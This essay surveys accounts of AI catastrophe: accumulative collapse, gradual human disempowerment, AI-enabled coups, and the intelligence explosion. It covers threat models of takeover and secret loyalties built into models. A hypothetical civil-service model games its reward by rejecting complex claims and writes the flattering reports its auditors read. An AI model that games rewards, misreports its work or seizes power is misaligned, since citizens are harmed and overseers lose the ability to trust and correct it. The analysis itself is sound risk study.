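| **Intelligence explosion** | Bensinger and colleagues: a superintelligence with the wrong goals kills everyone | Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar: a few people use AI to seize power |
| **No explosion** | Christiano in 2019: systems that seek influence spread until society breaks down | Kulveit and colleagues: institutions stop needing people and stop serving them |

The table's rows are divided less strictly than its columns. Plotters need much better AI than everyone else has, and an intelligence explosion is the most likely way to get it, though not the only one. People could also lose influence gradually after an explosion.

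### Damage that accumulates

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive kind, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence wipes out humanity or ruins its prospects. In the accumulative kind, smaller disruptions weaken society until it can no longer withstand a shock. The second works roughly like this:

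1. AI causes separate problems, such as fake news reports, insecure devices and lost jobs.
2. The problems spread, because banks, power grids, governments and media depend on one another.
3. They make each other worse. People who have lost their jobs may trust the government less, for example, and then believe more of the fake reports.
4. After some threshold, a shock that society would once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

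A hypothetical power grid shows why the threshold matters. Ten lines share a load equally, and each carries 80 units and can carry at most 100. If one line fails, the other nine carry about 89 each. If a second fails, the remaining eight carry exactly 100 each, and the grid still works. If a third fails, the last seven would have to carry about 114 each, so they all fail. An inspector who counted only blackouts would see nothing wrong until the whole grid failed. Engineers can prevent the blackout by never leaving more than two lines broken, so accumulative risk depends on damage arriving faster than people repair it.

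Kasirzadeh's own scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Nobody trusts official information, so governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

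Aligning AI with its users would prevent little of this, because those users could order the propaganda, the surveillance and even the cyberattack. The important institutions are those that absorb shocks, such as grid operators, financial regulators, courts and newspapers. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, as well as central oversight of the most advanced AI.

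One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but most of those economies recovered within a few years, partly because countries could trade vaccines and supplies, so it offers little evidence that the damage lasts. Kasirzadeh shows how a collapse could begin, but not that it would be permanent.

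If Kasirzadeh is right about the mechanism, the dispute between people who fear extinction and people who worry about present harms changes. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that his concerns differed from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". On Kasirzadeh's account, some of the harms that Gebru studies are early stages of an existential catastrophe, so work on them also reduces existential risk. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that this isn't true of all of them. A biased hiring program, for example, can ruin someone's career without bringing civilization closer to collapse.

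### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why governments and markets serve people, a question the other accounts mostly skip. Part of the answer is that people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. The rest is that institutions can't function without them. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labor, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. Companies need people both as workers and as customers with wages to spend.

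If AI does the work more cheaply than people, companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. Wages shrink, and so does people's share of total spending. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In one, people could be richer than ever, through benefits or investments, but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the other, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

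States have similar reasons to look after their citizens, since they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a totalitarian government needs guards, who may refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to a rentier state, which gets its income from sources such as oil and depends much less on taxing its people. Such governments can ignore most citizens as long as they pay the elite and the army.

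Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that destroys the communities that believe in it tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. That limit could weaken if AI systems also write, choose and spread ideas. A small example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out Sydney-like behavior in models from other companies. The pattern has done little harm, but it survived partly because models reproduce it easily.

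The usual checks may not help, because fixing a problem in one system can shift it to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can keep spending, but they now depend on the state for money, and the state no longer relies on their taxes. A government that protects people from harmful AI-made culture also gains power over what they read.

Making each AI system do what its owner asks would not prevent any of this, even if every owner had a sensible reason for asking. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction, because people need a large share of the world's resources to live well. They cite the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. His estimate is a personal guess, and the argument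 does not require a probability nearly that high.

Pensioners are a good counterexample to the idea that people matter only while they work. They do little paid work and pay less tax than they once did, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. Votes seem able to protect people who are no longer useful to the economy. Norway is still a democracy despite its enormous oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still need their children's work, and that Norway was already a democracy with a working, taxpaying population before it found oil. Both examples suggest that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, if people build them before those conditions end.

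*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another weakness: Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stalled while hospitals, armies and tax offices still needed people, citizens would keep much of their leverage. The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on AI becoming good enough to replace people almost everywhere, though it does not require an intelligence explosion.

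### Coups with obedient AI

A dictator needs police officers, soldiers and clerks to carry out his orders, and coups often fail because some of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A head of state could give orders to an automated army that is loyal to him alone. An insider at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model that government agencies later adopt. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone who might stop them. An intelligence explosion would make the third much easier, because a lead of a few months could become overwhelming.

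Alignment could make this danger worse if "aligned" means only that the system does what its operator wants. The better the AI obeys, the less the plotters need anyone else's consent. An AI that refuses unlawful orders would help, provided nobody can secretly retrain it. The important institutions are therefore those that decide whose orders an AI follows, including army procurement offices, legislatures, courts and the security teams of AI companies.

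A skeptic could object that automating an army means replacing its existing officers, who would notice the attempt. A president who wanted loyal robots would need years of budgets and the help of generals who stood to lose their jobs. This is a strong objection to the idea of a sudden coup in the near future. It is weaker against gradual replacement, because each purchase of drones can have an honest military reason, such as a rival country having bought more. It doesn't apply to robots with a secret loyalty, because officers could not see it.

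A commenter under *AI-enabled coups* adds that someone who attempts such a coup would probably also make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the coup and can't easily ask other people to control it. Someone who wants an AI without scruples is also poorly placed to check whether it has plans of its own. So although the two columns of the table describe different dangers, one could lead to the other.

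### A century of decisions in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, accepts that an intelligence explosion is likely but rejects the view that everything then depends on alignment. On that view, humanity loses control if AI is misaligned, and AI solves all our other problems if it is aligned.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They estimate that the world's research effort now grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount humans can do. To show the problem this could cause, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet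 ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought they would have made a much riskier decision if they had had only 24 hours.

Their list of dangers begins with AI takeover but includes many others. New weapons could include insect-sized drones, and one large aircraft hangar could hold enough of them to attack everyone on Earth. A few people could seize power or make their values permanent. Countries could race to claim resources in space. People might also create vast numbers of digital minds without knowing whether those minds can suffer. Competition after an intelligence explosion could also cause gradual disempowerment.

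An aligned superintelligence could help with some of these dangers, but others would arrive before it exists. Someone could use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and would then control the superintelligence once it was built. Some solutions also have to come early. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future power to a 20 percent chance of all of it, so they could agree to share while neither knows who will win. The winner would no longer have that reason to share. Faster computers also can't shorten the time that treaties and elections take.

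The main difficulty with preparing is that people may prepare for the wrong things. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that even someone who tried hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's biggest developments. This makes their general proposals, such as more accountable leaders and better tools for collective decisions, more convincing than their detailed proposals for space.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist and blogger Noah Smith (2026) questions the focus on an explosion. He writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he encounters in San Francisco or on technology blogs is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. He is increasingly skeptical "that this is the right discussion we should be having". He describes both sides of that discussion. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas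 found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, expects AI to master AI research as suddenly as it mastered mathematics, because a computer can check the results in both.

Smith does not dismiss the danger from AI. In September he wrote that people needed to make skeptics "properly scared" (Smith, 2026, in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*).

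The other accounts give his doubt considerable support. Gradual disempowerment could happen without an intelligence explosion, and so could a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen. Governments therefore shouldn't wait for economists to settle whether ideas are getting harder to find before acting on these risks.

But the speed of AI progress determines which remedies are useful. A legislature that takes three years to notice a problem, pass a law and enforce it can correct itself ten times in thirty years, but not once in a two-year intelligence explosion. The chance of an explosion is therefore a reason to pass some laws early, even for people who think the worst dangers lie elsewhere.

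### A civil service of loyal machines

Several of these dangers could occur together. Suppose an elected president replaces 300,000 civil servants with copies of one AI model over six years. Pensions arrive on time, taxes fall and most voters are pleased. The president then orders the pension office to delay payments in districts that voted against him.

Under the old system, the order would have passed through about 30 officials. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of refusing or telling a journalist, there would have been about a 4 percent chance that none of them did. The 30 copies of the model all react in the same way, so if the model has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the order has a 90 percent chance of going through. A model that reliably refused unlawful orders would be better than the officials, since real officials have often obeyed terrible ones. But whether the order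 goes through now depends on one design decision and on who can change it.

If the model obeys the president, a test for hidden goals would find nothing wrong, because the only harmful goal is the president's. The useful questions here come from the institutional account: who wrote the model's instructions, whether a court can read its records, and whether the legislature can stop paying for it.

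Now suppose the president is honest and the courts work. The developer rewarded the model for closing cases, and it has learned to reject complicated claims and write rejection letters that discourage people from appealing. It also writes the reports that the auditors read, so every office looks excellent. Nobody has given a bad order, and adding auditors wouldn't help if they read the same reports. Someone has to treat the model as an agent and investigate what it learned to pursue.

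In a third version, the model is honest and lawful for twenty years. By then nobody else knows how to run the pension office, and the government lives on taxes from AI companies. A new president proposes, legally, to halve everyone's pension. Citizens can still vote, but they have no other way to put pressure on the government, because there are no civil servants left to strike and most people pay too little tax for a protest to cost the government much.

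| Safeguard | President abuses the system | Model learned the wrong goal | Citizens lose leverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests for hidden goals | Only if he planted a secret loyalty | Helps | No help |
| A model that refuses unlawful orders | Helps, until he changes the law | No help | No help |
| Courts and legislators who can read its records | Helps | Helps if the records are accurate | Helps a little |
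| Enough trained officials to run essential services | Helps, because they can refuse | Helps, because the government can switch the model off | Helps, because they can strike |

Only the last safeguard clearly helps in all three versions. Like the power company's extra operators, the officials would cost money every year.

### What the two camps could share

Skeptics of an intelligence explosion and people who fear a rogue superintelligence could both support regulating closed loops, in which AI improves AI without people, though for different reasons. In a comment on Anthropic's figures for automated research, Narayanan, a skeptic, denies that they mean an intelligence explosion is close, and notes that the highest of the company's automation levels was still at zero. But he thinks a closed loop is arguably a better target for regulation than large amounts of computing power or superintelligence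 as such. He wants people to remain a bottleneck in the process because that keeps them in control.

Better security at AI companies also serves both camps, since a stolen model could help a dictator or escape control. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a strategy from the research organization RAND that includes other measures useful to both camps, such as tracking computing power, developing technology to verify agreements and preparing plans for a crisis. The strategy also aims to secure an advantage for the United States, which people who worry about concentrated power may like less.

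The camps have to choose when a remedy for one danger makes another worse. The hardest choice is how many organizations should have the most capable AI. A few developers would be easier to stop than many if a system went rogue, but a small group would also need to control only those few to stage a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centers spread across democratic countries and many parties to have access to the best AI. As a compromise, a few inspected sites could train models for several companies and countries to share, although the people running those sites would still have a great deal of power.

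Obedience presents a similar problem. An AI that refuses unlawful orders protects people from a tyrant, but it must judge for itself what is lawful, and it could be wrong. Developers could let it refuse tasks but train it never to resist shutdown or correction. It would then refuse the president's order without gaining control of the pension office. This would not stop a president who could retrain it in secret, so a court or legislature would have to approve changes to its instructions.

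They also disagree about how much to give up. MIRI calls for an aggressive policy response, while Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people can stay in control without drastic measures. Kulveit and colleagues want to limit how far even safe and useful AI replaces people, which neither side emphasizes. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They admit that such rules sacrifice value and that companies would try to get around them. A country that adopted the rules alone could fall behind its rivals, so Kulveit and colleagues expect them mainly to buy time.

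This conflict would appear first in the civil service. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove obstacles to using advanced AI, because officials without it could not keep up with an intelligence explosion. Kulveit and colleagues warn that governments that hand their work to AI will need their citizens less. A government could address much of both concerns by using AI to draft, check and advise while officials keep the authority to decide. But if events moved so fast that officials had only 20 minutes for each decision, they would mostly approve whatever the AI recommended.
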